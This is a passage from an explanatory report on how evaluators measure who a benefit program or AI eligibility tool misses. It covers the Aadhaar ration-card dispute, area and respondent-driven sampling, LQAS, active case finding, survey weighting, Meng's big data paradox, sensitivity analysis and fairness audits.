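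Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accepted the findings on exclusion, which matched those of a 2017 survey of 890 households by Drèze, Khera and others. They objected to how Muralidharan and colleagues had summarized the study for the public. A tweet and several articles gave the impression that a randomized experiment had shown Aadhaar reducing "leakage", the gap between the grain the state sends out and the grain people receive. Leakage did not fall in the randomized part of the study, only under reconciliation. Reconciliation had no control group, and the state suspended it after four months.

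The critics also doubted that the fall meant less corruption. Drèze told The Wire that calling it a success was like shooting out a car's tires and then taking credit for the lighter traffic. The critics thought the state had briefly recovered grain that shopkeepers kept in earlier months, and had taken much of it from customers. Over the four months, 49% of the cut in supplies in the areas with early devices came out of what households received.

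Muralidharan and his co-authors replied in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the critics had challenged only two important results and didn't dispute most of the findings. They defended their methods and still conclude that leakage fell. As further evidence, they note that shopkeepers in areas that got devices early expected the bribe for a shop license to be 72% lower, which suggests that the shopkeepers expected less chance to steal, although only a minority answered that question. The team also estimates that reconciliation would have cut leakage without hurting customers if the state had ignored old stocks and started from zero. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi call that estimate very speculative.

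The critics are right about the summaries, because a reader who sees "experimental evidence" beside a claim of reduced leakage will assume that the claim came from the experiment. But the dispute does not affect the exclusion findings, and both sides rely on the same household interviews. State officials often cited the fall in grain shipments as proof that corruption had fallen. Only the interviews showed that part of the saving was food that real families had gone without.

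### Sampling the eligible or sampling the deleted

An evaluator can sample the people who should get the benefit or the people the program removed. In Jharkhand, 88% of deleted cards belonged to real households, but only about 5% of real households in the sample (187 of roughly 3,850) lost their cards. The first figure shows how inaccurate the deletion rule was, and the second shows how much of the population it hurt. Someone who confused them could wrongly conclude that the state had cut off most of its cardholders.

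Evaluators can find wrongly deleted households with a much smaller sample if they draw it from a list of deletions. Muralidharan and colleagues sampled 3,901 cards to find 187 such households, but 213 cards drawn from such a list would have yielded about as many. Evaluators need access to the list, though, and as of September 2020 Jharkhand had not released its own despite repeated requests. A sample of deletions also misses people who never enrolled and people who, like some in Jharkhand, kept their cards but received nothing at the shop. Evaluators have to sample from everyone eligible to find these people.

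The deletions have continued. According to The Week's *Names of 50 000 ‘silent’ ration card holders deleted* (2025), officials in East Singhbhum, a district of Jharkhand, identified 164,237 "silent" cardholders who had not used their cards for at least six months. By August 2025 they had deleted 50,323 of the names, found 576 cardholders eligible, and were still checking the rest. Only about 1% of the settled cases had been found eligible. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier tracing, although the two groups differ, because a family that hasn't collected food for six months is more likely to have moved away or not to need it.

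A family may also have stopped coming because its members' fingerprints kept failing or the shop kept turning them away. In the records, these families look the same as those that left. By visiting a random 400 of the 50,323, an evaluator could estimate the share of real, eligible households to within about 5 percentage points.

The same approach would work for newer kinds of identity check. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway* reports that the opposition politician Jairam Ramesh has criticized the use of face recognition for benefits at government childcare centers, claiming that such measures exclude the poorest people. Evaluators could test that claim by sampling families from the centers' lists before the check begins and visiting them afterward, ideally with some centers starting later as a control group.

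To sample eligible people, surveyors have to know where they live. Surveyors chose the areas for Togo's household survey using the 2011 census, which was then seven years old. The India Forum's *Frozen in Place* points out that India repeatedly postponed its census while its benefit databases grew. Surveyors who rely on an old census will send too few interviewers to places that have grown since, and a sample drawn from addresses cannot include people who sleep on the street or move with the harvest.

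## How do you sample people who are on no list?

An ordinary survey starts from a sampling frame, the list or map from which surveyors choose people. Anyone missing from the frame has no chance of being selected, however many people the surveyors interview from it. Some people, such as migrants without papers, may stay off official lists on purpose.

A survey can find too few members of a rare group even when its sampling frame is perfect. A standard nutrition survey examines 900 children in 30 places. In the Mchinji district of Malawi in 2003, about 1.6% of children under five had severe acute malnutrition, so such a survey would have found about 14 of them. If three of the 14 were in a feeding program, the true share of severely malnourished children in the program could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%.

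Surveyors also tend to choose the 30 places in proportion to population. Myatt, Feleke and colleagues (2005) point out in *A field trial of a survey method for estimating the coverage* that most of the interviews then take place in the largest communities, and thinly populated areas far from any clinic may get none. The survey can therefore show adequate coverage when there is almost none outside the towns. Surveyors still use this design for more common conditions. In *Estimating program coverage in the treatment of acute malnutrition*, Heymsfield, Radin and colleagues (2025) used it in four African countries for acute malnutrition, which includes both moderate and severe cases.

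### Area sampling

In area sampling, surveyors divide a map into small areas, choose some at random, and then list and interview everyone they find there. If they choose 20 of a town's 200 blocks, everyone in town has a one-in-ten chance of inclusion, including people who are on no list. Suppose the surveyors find 150 adults who qualify for a benefit, of whom 90 don't receive it. They can then estimate that the town has about 1,500 eligible adults and that about 60% of them don't receive the benefit (the exclusion error).

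Area sampling assumes that each person belongs to exactly one area and that surveyors find everyone in the areas they visit. Someone who sleeps in two blocks has two chances of being included, but surveyors can correct for this by counting people only where they slept the night before. The second assumption is harder to guarantee where buildings are locked or residents fear officials. The Post-Enumeration Survey, which checks the US census, is a large example of area sampling.

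Myatt and colleagues used a simpler version in Mchinji to find out how many severely malnourished children were in a feeding program. They laid a grid of 10-kilometer squares over a census map and kept the 30 squares that were mostly inside the district. In each square, a team started with the community nearest the center and worked outward, visiting as many as it could in a day. Three teams took ten days to cover 151 communities.

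Overall coverage was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 26.3%. It was highest near the three feeding centers and along the main roads to them, reaching 50% in one square. In nine squares, the teams found no child in treatment. The grid showed program staff where to go, and they acted on the lack of coverage in the southwest. A survey of 30 clusters would have given only one figure for the whole district.

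A regular grid can give misleading results if it lines up with the terrain, so that every square's center falls in a valley. The method also assumes that communities near the center of a square have about the same coverage as the rest of it. Because the researchers dropped squares that were mostly outside the district, they missed about a tenth of its land, all of it at the edges.

### Active case finding

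The Malawi teams didn't examine every child in the 151 communities. They asked local people to lead them to the malnourished ones. FANTA's *The SQUEAC Method*, a manual from a US-funded nutrition project, describes how this active case finding works:

1. Surveyors interview local people to learn which words they use for malnutrition and its signs, and which words carry a stigma.
2. They ask midwives, traditional healers and other informants to take them to children who are thin or sick, have swollen legs or feet, or attend a feeding program.
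3. They measure each child to confirm the case, then ask the mother and neighbors whether they know of others.
4. They continue until they are sure that they have found every case in the community, even if they already have as many as they wanted.
5. They ask whether each child is in the program and, if not, why.

The choice of informants affects the result. Volunteers who work for the program may not want to show surveyors the children it has missed, which can make coverage look too high. If surveyors forget to ask about children who already attend, coverage looks too low.

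Myatt and colleagues compared this approach with three kinds of group screening, including one in which every child in a community was examined at a central place. All four methods found the same children, but a team using informants could cover up to six communities a day.

SQUEAC, short for semi-quantitative evaluation of access and coverage, uses case finding to check suspicions from a program's own records. Suppose a program admits children whose upper arms measure less than 115 millimeters around. If many are far below that when they arrive, they have probably gone untreated for some time, and others like them may still be at home. Investigators combine such clues with interviews and a map of where patients live to predict where coverage is low, then search a few communities there.

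In one such search, surveyors found 12 severely malnourished children, three of whom were in the program. That is too few for a precise percentage, so FANTA uses a rule of thumb that classifies coverage as above 50% only if more than half the cases are in treatment. Counting three more children who were recovering in the program would raise coverage from 3 in 12 to 6 in 15, which is still below half. Asking why children aren't in the program can reveal problems that no record would show. In another investigation, some children had become severely malnourished while attending a program for milder cases, and its staff had not noticed and weren't sure how to transfer them.

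Investigators can estimate coverage for the whole program by combining their earlier findings with a final survey. They first express what they already believe as the result of an imaginary survey. For example, a belief that coverage is about 41% might become a survey of 49 children, 20 of them in treatment. If a real survey of 49 children then finds 10 in treatment, or 20%, the combined estimate is 30 out of 98, or 31%. This method requires fewer interviews, but a confident guess that is too high can make coverage look better than it is. FANTA's *Technical Appendix* reports that early users tended to be too confident, and it now recommends that the real survey be at least as large as the imaginary one. *Impact of Integration of Severe Acute Malnutrition Treatment in Primary Health Care* describes how researchers in Niger used the full procedure in 2018 and 2019 to measure coverage before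 and after community health workers began treating malnutrition.

The method depends on finding nearly all the cases, because the ones informants know about are unlikely to be a random selection. A child who attends a clinic every week may be better known than one whose parents keep to themselves. FANTA says surveyors in its own tests found all or nearly all severe cases when they did the work well, but a later test in Nigeria was less encouraging.

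For *Active and adaptive case finding to estimate therapeutic program coverage* (2019), Isanaka, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues searched 15 villages in Sokoto State with informants, then went to every house the next day. The informants led them to 59 children who were severely malnourished or recovering, and the house-to-house visits found 75, including 52 of the same children. From this overlap, they used capture–recapture to estimate that there were 85 cases in all, so the informants had led them to about 70%. Estimated coverage was 40% with informants and 35% with house-to-house visits. The difference could be chance, but one would expect a lower estimate from the house-to-house visits, because only 6 of the 23 children found only that way were in treatment.

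The true share may be lower than 70%. The team asked the families it found on the first day to stay home on the second, which would have increased the overlap between the two days and made the estimated total too small. The effect may be slight, because the team also asked village leaders to pass on the same request to everyone.

Active case finding works poorly in refugee camps and in parts of cities where people come and go, because neighbors don't know one another. It also does much worse than house-to-house visits at finding moderate malnutrition, which is harder to see. In both situations, FANTA recommends visiting every home and asking who lives there before asking to measure anyone, so that parents don't leave out a sleeping child.

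### Lot quality assurance sampling

A health manager with limited money may only need to know which districts to help first. Lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS) identifies those districts with very few interviews. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed it in the 1920s to check batches of factory goods, called lots, without inspecting every item. In public health, a lot is usually the area that one clinic or team serves.

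Valadez, Vollmer and colleagues (2026), in *Using LQAS to Monitor and Manage Vaccination Programs*, recommend 19 children per area. The manager first sets two levels of coverage, such as a target of 80% and an unacceptable level of 50%. Surveyors then:

1. list the villages in the area with their approximate populations;
2. choose 19 interview locations at random, giving larger villages a proportionally larger chance;
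3. divide each chosen village into segments, pick one at random, and pick a starting house within it;
4. find a child of the right age and check whether the child has had the vaccine.

If at least 13 of the 19 children have had it, the area passes. Otherwise it fails, and the manager sends help.

The number 13 comes from the binomial distribution. If true coverage is *p*, the chance that an area passes is

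*P*(pass) = Σ C(19, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)^(19 − *k*), summed from *k* = 13 to 19

where C(19, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* children out of 19. With 80% coverage, the area wrongly fails 6.8% of the time. With 50% coverage, it wrongly passes 8.4% of the time. A cut-off of 12 would wrongly pass 18% of areas with 50% coverage, and a cut-off of 14 would wrongly fail 16% of those with 80%. Of all the possible cut-offs, 13 gives the smallest total error.

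| True coverage | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 90% | More than 99% |

A pass therefore doesn't mean coverage is 80%, since two thirds of areas with 70% coverage also pass. Valadez and colleagues warn about this, but they also write that a failing area is very likely to have coverage below 50%, which doesn't follow. Suppose 20 areas have 50% coverage, 40 have 60% and 40 have 80%. About 49 will fail, and about 28 of those will have 60% coverage. The manager would still be right to help the failing areas, but shouldn't report that their coverage is below 50%.

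LQAS classifies an area and doesn't estimate its rate. If 12 of 19 children have had the vaccine, the manager shouldn't announce that coverage is 63%, because the margin of error is more than 20 points either way. To estimate a rate, the manager can combine several areas and weight each by its population. Five areas give a sample of 95 children and a margin of about 10 points for the whole region.

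The error rates hold only if the 19 children are a random sample of those in the area. Families near the clinic are the most likely to have used it, so interviewing the first 19 there would not give a representative sample. The sample also depends on the list of villages, so an unlisted settlement can't be selected. Valadez and colleagues advise surveyors to go over the list with local health staff, who may know of new arrivals such as refugees.

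A team funded by the vaccine alliance Gavi tried the method in Kumbotso, in Nigeria's Kano State, treating each of its 11 wards as a lot. It was looking for places with many "zero-dose" children, who had not received a first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough by their first birthday. A similar project in Mali used the zones of individual community health workers as lots and completed 1,144 interviews in 28 of them. It had to drop the Yorosso district because of insecurity, so it has no results for the children there, who may have been among the hardest for vaccinators to reach.

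LQAS is most useful when coverage varies from place to place. If coverage is poor everywhere, nearly every area fails and the manager learns little about where to start. LQAS is also badly suited to studying a rare group, because surveyors might have to knock on hundreds of doors to find 19 members.

### Respondent-driven sampling

Members of some groups don't want strangers to find them, and even their neighbors may not know they belong. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed respondent-driven sampling for such cases and described it in a 1997 paper on people who inject drugs in Connecticut. Researchers interview a few members of the group, pay them, and give each some coupons, often three, to pass on to other members they know. Anyone who brings in a coupon gets an interview, a payment and coupons of their own, and the person who recruited them gets a further payment. The researchers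 never need to ask for anyone's name. After several rounds, the sample should depend less on who was interviewed first.

Someone with many acquaintances is more likely to receive a coupon, so the raw sample has too many well-connected people. Researchers therefore ask each participant how many members of the group they know, and weight their answers by the inverse of that number. Erik Volz and Heckathorn set out this form of the estimate in 2008:

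estimated share = Σ(*yᵢ* / *dᵢ*) / Σ(1 / *dᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if person *i* has the trait of interest and 0 if not, and *dᵢ* is the number of group members that person knows.

Suppose a city wants to know what share of its undocumented workers use a free clinic, and recruits 100 of them.

| | Participants | Acquaintances each | Use the clinic | Total weight | Weight of clinic users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
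| Well connected | 60 | 20 | 45 | 60 / 20 = 3 | 45 / 20 = 2.25 |
| Isolated | 40 | 5 | 10 | 40 / 5 = 8 | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| All | 100 | | 55 | 11 | 4.25 |

In the raw sample, 55% use the clinic. The weighted estimate is lower, at 4.25 / 11, or 39%, because isolated workers are less likely to use the clinic and the coupons reached too few of them.

The assumption most likely to fail is that people pass their coupons to acquaintances at random, since they may prefer close friends or people who need the money. The weights also rely on participants' guesses about how many people they know. Weighting can't account for a worker who knows nobody else in the group, because that person will never receive a coupon.

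Nicky McCreesh and colleagues tested the method in rural Uganda, where researchers already had data on all 2,402 male heads of household in the study population. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012), they report that recruitment by coupon reached 927 of these men and under-represented younger and better-off ones. Weighting didn't correct this. Only about a third of the weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the raw percentages, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 50–74% of the time.

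The intervals were too narrow partly because people tend to recruit others like themselves, so ten people from one chain provide less information than ten strangers. Sharad Goel and Matthew Salganik simulated the method on 85 known social networks for *Assessing Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2010). Even when all its assumptions held, the method was much less accurate than researchers had generally thought. If its variance is five times that of a simple random sample, 500 interviews give only as much precision as 100 from a simple random sample.

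These results make me doubt small differences between groups in a respondent-driven sample. Evaluators can still use the method to show that a problem exists and learn how people describe it, which may be all they need at the start. Health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, use respondent-driven sampling to study HIV risk among people who inject drugs.

### Finding people an eligibility tool misses

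Area sampling has already helped researchers test an AI system, since the household survey used in the nationwide simulation in Togo sampled places first and then households. The documented uses of the other three methods are in health programs, but none of the four methods depends on how a program chooses the people it serves.

Suppose a city uses software to enroll poor households in a heating discount by comparing tax and benefit records. To apply active case finding, an evaluator would define a case using the discount's published rules, not the software's output, which would leave out eligible households that the software misjudged. The evaluator would choose neighborhoods from a map and ask food-bank volunteers, school secretaries and shopkeepers which households there struggle to heat their homes. Interviewers would visit those households, check their eligibility, and ask whether they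 get the discount and who else has trouble heating their home. With a household's permission, they could also check whether it appears in the software's logs.

They might find 40 eligible households, of which 14 get the discount. The other 26 could break down like this:

| Why the household has no discount | Households | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| No tax or benefit record | 11 | Nothing |
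| Records under two spellings of a name | 6 | Two partial records |
| Never answered a letter asking for proof of address | 5 | An open case |
| Refused by the tool | 4 | A complete decision |

An auditor who looked only at completed decisions would see 18 of these households and an approval rate of 78%, but coverage among all 40 is 35%. The right repair also depends on why a household isn't covered. Retraining the model might help the four households it refused, but the six with two spellings need better matching, and the 11 with no record need another way to apply.

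Poverty is harder for neighbors to see than severe malnutrition, so informants would probably miss more cases than they did in Nigeria. The evaluator should check how many they miss by going to every door in a few of the same blocks. In apartment buildings where people don't know their neighbors, going door to door from the start would be better. A family may have stayed out of the city's records for a good reason, so the evaluator should not give their names to the city without their consent.

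## Can weighting or imputation make up for missing people?

Field surveys are slow and expensive, so evaluators often try to correct the data they already have. They can give more weight to some people to stand in for missing people, or fill the gaps with estimates. Either approach can improve a figure for the whole population, but only if the data include people similar enough to those left out.

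### Counting some people more than once

Suppose a town has 600 homeowners and 400 renters. An AI tool that assesses health risks has data on 540 of the homeowners and 100 of the renters. It misjudges 54 of those homeowners (10%) and 40 of those renters (40%). Its error rate among people in the data is 94 out of 640, or about 15%. This understates the error rate for the whole town, because the data include so few renters.

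Inverse probability weighting corrects for missing people by dividing each person's result by their probability of being in the data. If renters had a 25% chance of being in the data, each renter who is in it counts as four people.

| | Homeowners | Renters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the town | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| In the data | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Inclusion probability | 90% | 25% | |
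| Weight per person | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | |
| Misjudged, in the data | 54 | 40 | 94 |
| Misjudged, after weighting | 60 | 160 | 220 |

The corrected error rate is 220 out of 1,000, or 22%. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × Σ(*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*)

*N* is the size of the population, *yᵢ* is 1 if the tool misjudges person *i* and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is that person's inclusion probability.

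Surveyors who draw a random sample know each person's chance of being included because they set it. Nobody sets the chance that a person ends up in an AI system's data, so the evaluator has to estimate it, and small mistakes can matter a lot. Someone with an estimated chance of 1% counts as 100 people, but should count as only 50 if the true chance is 2%.

In post-stratification, the evaluator sorts people into groups whose sizes are known from a census, then weights each group's error rate by its share of the population. This avoids estimating each person's chance of appearing in the data. Here it gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40%, which is again 22%. Kallus and Zhou used the same idea to reweight New York's stop-and-frisk records by race and precinct.

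### When weighting works

Weighting requires the data to be missing at random. In the town, this means the tool would be wrong about the 300 missing renters as often as the 100 it has data on. If the missing renters have more complicated illnesses, 22% is too low.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain that no statistical test can show whether the gaps in a dataset depend only on recorded traits or also on the missing values themselves, because checking would require the missing values. Tests can sometimes rule out the simplest case, in which the gaps occur purely by chance, as they did for all three of the study's datasets, on US incomes, Florida defendants and *Titanic* passengers.

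Weighting also requires everyone to have some chance of being in the data, a condition called positivity. Suppose the tool collects its data through a phone app, and 100 of the 400 renters have no phone. Their inclusion probability is zero, so their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and they also have no records to attach a weight to.

An evaluator who doesn't know about the phones will still give each renter in the data a weight of 4. The weights will add up to 1,000, which matches the census, so nothing will look wrong. But renters with phones will represent renters without them. If the tool would misjudge 70% of the renters without phones, the town's true error rate is 25%, not 22%.

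According to *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018), the size of such an error depends on the share of people with no chance of inclusion and how much they differ from everyone else. Here they are 10% of the town, and their error rate is 30 points higher than that of the renters who stand in for them, so the estimate is off by 3 points. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) notes that the method would fail even if the evaluator knew everyone else's inclusion probability exactly.

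Missing data is a much less serious problem when a group has a low chance of being included than when it has no chance at all. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) simulates both cases. When members of an under-represented group had a lower chance of inclusion, positivity still held (everyone had some chance of being included), and an estimator that predicted the missing outcomes by regression did well. An evaluator should therefore check whether a group is rare in the data or absent from it.

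Researchers often assume that everyone in the population had a chance of being included. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) acknowledges that hard-to-reach people may have no such chance, as when only households with broadband can answer a web survey. For simplicity, it then assumes that both samples come from lists representing the whole population.

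### Why a huge dataset can be badly wrong

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error in an unweighted average is always the product of three numbers:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

The first, *ρ*, is the correlation between being in the data and having the outcome. The second depends only on *f*, the fraction of the population in the data. The third, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies from person to person.

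In the town as first described, with an error rate of 22%, *ρ* is −0.235. It is negative because people the tool misjudges are less likely to be in the data. The data cover 64% of adults, so the second term is √(0.36 / 0.64) = 0.75. The standard deviation is 0.414. Multiplying the three gives −0.073, which matches the 7.3-point gap between the unweighted rate of 14.7% and the true rate of 22%.

The identity holds exactly regardless of how people entered the data, provided the recorded values are correct. But an evaluator can't use it to correct an estimate, because *ρ* compares people in the data with people outside it. They can calculate *ρ* only after learning the true answer from another source, such as an election result.

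Meng estimated that, in a large online survey about the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between answering and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error would still be tiny, because it depends on the number of answers. More data can therefore make people more confident in a wrong estimate, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

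High coverage does help. Meng compares administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey that samples 1% and gets answers from 60% of those sampled. The second term in the identity is 0.5 for the records and about 13 for the survey, so the records give the better average unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If the records covered half the population, the threshold would be about 13 times. An AI system with data on most people can give a fairly accurate overall average and still be badly wrong about a small group it rarely covers.

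Weighting reduces the error if it brings the correlation closer to zero. But unequal weights also increase the second term, so poorly chosen weights can make an estimate worse.

### Two surveys that overstated vaccination

Two very large online surveys tracked how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the surveys' estimates with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and used Meng's identity to analyze the errors.

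| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 per wave |
| Overestimate in May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points |
| People it could not invite | Adults not active on Facebook | Residents of the roughly 20% of addresses with no linked cell phone number or email |
| Traits used for weighting | Age, sex, state | Age, sex, state, race, education |

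The Facebook survey put vaccination at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The survey had 250,000 responses, for which a simple margin of error would be about 0.2 points. Bradley and colleagues found that it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

A rough calculation shows that a very weak correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey can produce such an error. About one in 1,000 adults answered each week, so the second term in Meng's identity is about 32. The standard deviation is about 0.5. Ignoring the weights, an error of 0.17 then requires a correlation of about 0.01. That would arise if about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answered, compared with 6 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults.

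Both surveys started with random samples, but few of the people they invited took part. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, reports response rates of 6.6–7.8% for the Household Pulse survey. She suggests that people who opposed vaccines were less likely to answer questions about the pandemic, especially if the government was asking. Weighting by race and education can't correct for that if vaccinated people are still more likely to answer than unvaccinated people of the same race and education. People the surveys could never invite may also have had lower vaccination rates. The total error doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

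In India, too, a larger survey was less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a Facebook-based survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, with a designed survey of about 2,700 people. The average error was 37% for the Facebook-based survey and 14% for the designed one.

### Filling in a blank and inventing a row

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. A lender can estimate an applicant's missing income from their occupation, age and address. As Tucker explains, this doesn't work for the many excluded people who are missing every relevant input.

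Companies often don't impute even when they could. Tucker reports that many real systems return no prediction when data are missing, including systems from companies that are owned by credit bureaus or work closely with them. She bases this on research about data brokers that she did with Neumann and others.

An evaluator who wants only a population figure can invent records for the missing people, for instance by copying the answers of similar people. Uruguay's statistics office tried this after its 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) reports that in the capital, Montevideo, the census missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest.

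The office first added about 350,000 people who appeared in other government records. This corrected the total, but those records gave only sex, age and approximate location, not schooling or housing conditions. For households it had not reached, the office also tried copying answers from similar households that had taken part. The results barely changed, because the copied answers came from people the census had reached and so reproduced the same skew.

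The office then turned to weighting, using online census forms to estimate how hard people were to reach in each of about 4,500 small areas. Census workers still had to visit households that had answered online to confirm their addresses. If workers in one area linked only 70% of the online forms to a home, the office took this as a sign that they had also missed about 30% of the other households there. It gave more weight to the households they did reach, then adjusted the weights to match population totals by age, sex and region.

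This approach is "doubly robust", meaning that the estimates are sound if either of two models is correct: the model of who took part, or an implied model that predicts an outcome, such as schooling, from age, sex and region. The first could be wrong if households that answer online are easier to find at home than those that don't, and the second if poor people have less schooling than richer people of the same age, sex and region. The method also assumes the population totals are correct, although people who work informally are more likely to be missing from the government records used to produce them. The office's estimates of who was missing agreed well with a separate coverage survey, but only nationally and for broad groups.

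Even perfect weighting or imputation would fix only the statistics. A lender's estimated error rate may account for people with no credit file, but those people still can't get a loan.

### Testing a model before a hospital uses it

A hospital may want to know how well a model will work for its patients before any of their outcomes are known. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to estimate this from another hospital's records. This is difficult because the two hospitals have different kinds of patients, and the other hospital's records include outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered a test.

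Their method gives each tested patient two weights and multiplies them. Suppose patients over 80 are 10% of the first hospital's patients and 20% of the second's, so each should count twice. If the first hospital tested only a quarter of its patients over 80, each tested patient must also stand in for four. The model's error on each of them therefore counts eight times:

average error at the new hospital = average of (*p*_T / *p*_S) × (*D* / *π*_S) × *L* over the first hospital's patients

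Here *p*_T is how common that kind of patient is at the new hospital, and *p*_S is how common they are at the first one. *D* is 1 if the first hospital tested the patient and 0 if not, *π*_S is the chance of a test, and *L* is the model's error. To make the estimate more stable, Ulichney and Coston combine these weights with a second model that predicts the error for each kind of patient.

The method rests on four assumptions:

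- Among patients with the same recorded features, whether a doctor ordered the test is unrelated to the outcome.
- Patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the first hospital had some chance of a test.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the first one.

The data can't confirm the first two.

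Ulichney and Coston tested the method on records from US intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes so they would know the right answer, and made outcomes increasingly likely to be missing for older patients. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes or only for the differences between patients could be misleading, though at some hospitals one of them had a similar overall error.

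They then used real results from four kinds of laboratory test. For a marker of heart trouble at two hospitals, and for low blood oxygen at one, their method estimated a significantly higher error than the unadjusted estimate. Nobody knows which estimate is right, because the untested patients' outcomes are unknown.

Further simulations broke the assumptions one at a time. The method still worked well when some patients had almost no chance of being tested. But when something unrecorded affected both the testing and the outcome, every method became biased. This could happen when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell.

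The new hospital must also have records of its patients' features. The method can therefore estimate errors for patients whose outcomes are unknown, but not for sick people who never reach the hospital. Lenders face a similar problem with applicants they rejected, and economists have developed other methods for that case.

### What the data show without any assumptions

An evaluator who doesn't trust these assumptions can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a system covers 70% of a population and makes errors on 10% of the people it covers, which is 7% of the population. The error rate for the whole population would be 7% if the system made no errors on the other 30%, and 37% if it got all of them wrong.

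In general, if a system covers a share *c* of the population and has a measured error rate *e* among those people, the population rate lies between *c* × *e* and *c* × *e* + (1 − *c*). The range is as wide as the share of people not covered, here 30 points. Collecting more data on people the system already covers doesn't narrow it.

These bounds also show that two groups with the same measured error rate may have very different true rates. If the system covers 95% of group A and 60% of group B, and its measured error rate is 10% for both, the true rate is between 9.5% and 14.5% for group A and between 6% and 46% for group B. The system could therefore make slightly fewer errors for group B than for group A, or many more.

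The bounds are nearly useless when coverage is low. Only about 7% of the people invited to the Household Pulse survey answered, so the bounds on the vaccination rate among those invited would be about 93 points wide.

### Trying out different assumptions

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between assuming that missing people resemble everyone else and assuming nothing about them. The evaluator tries a range of assumptions and reports how the answer changes. For the system that covers 70% of people with a 10% error rate:

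| Error rate among people not covered | Error rate in the population |
|---|---|
| 10% (same as those covered) | 10% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 100% | 37% |

If a regulator accepts an error rate of up to 15%, the system fails once the error rate among people not covered exceeds about 27%. The evaluator can then ask whether a rate that high is plausible, which is easier to argue about than whether data are missing at random.

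A small field survey can help answer that. Suppose an evaluator interviews a random sample of 100 of the people not covered and finds that the system misjudges 25 of them. The population rate is then about 14.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points from the new sample. This narrows the range of possible rates from 30 points to about 5.

Without a field survey, the evaluator can use traits such as age and education to look for signs of bias. Andridge re-examined the vaccination surveys this way. Her method predicts each respondent's chance of vaccination from their traits, then compares the average prediction among respondents with the average for the whole population. If the respondents' average is higher, the survey probably overstates vaccination.

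How much to correct depends on a number, *φ*, that the data can't reveal. At *φ* = 0, people's decisions to respond depend only on their traits, so the data are missing at random. At *φ* = 1, they depend on vaccination itself. The method multiplies the difference in traits by

(*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*r*) / (*φr* + (1 − *φ*))

where *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the underlying tendency to be vaccinated. If *r* is 0.8, this factor runs from 0.8 at *φ* = 0 to 1.25 at *φ* = 1, which is a narrow range. If *r* is 0.2, it runs from 0.2 to 5. Better predictors therefore give a more useful answer.

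In 2023, when the true figures were available for comparison, Andridge found that the method could have shown the direction of both surveys' errors and given useful bounds on the true rate. But if respondents' traits match the population's, the method has no difference to multiply, so it makes essentially no correction, even if unvaccinated people of every age and education level refuse to answer.

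### What an audit should disclose

Making any of these corrections separately for each group requires knowing who belongs to it, but many organizations don't record race or sex for everyone. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examines how much such gaps affect an audit that compares several ways of making a model fairer and recommends one.

Tomar used US census survey data for four prediction tasks, such as predicting income. He hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the fairness methods and checked whether the audit's recommendation changed. It changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When he kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, it changed 53.8% of the time. The changes seen with hidden labels may therefore be ordinary instability, which an auditor who published only the first figure would have blamed on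 the missing labels.

That comparison is not quite fair, because a new seed also changed which people were in the sample. Tomar acknowledges that a stricter baseline could be lower. He also kept the true labels to measure the results, which a real auditor with incomplete records couldn't do. The experiment therefore shows how missing labels affect the choice of method, but not how well an auditor could measure harm without them.

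Tomar proposes nine things that every audit should report. They include how many records lack a label, whether some groups lose labels more often than others, and how much the results change when the auditor reruns the audit. He also wants auditors to report which combination of race and sex fares worst, and how often the answer changes between runs.

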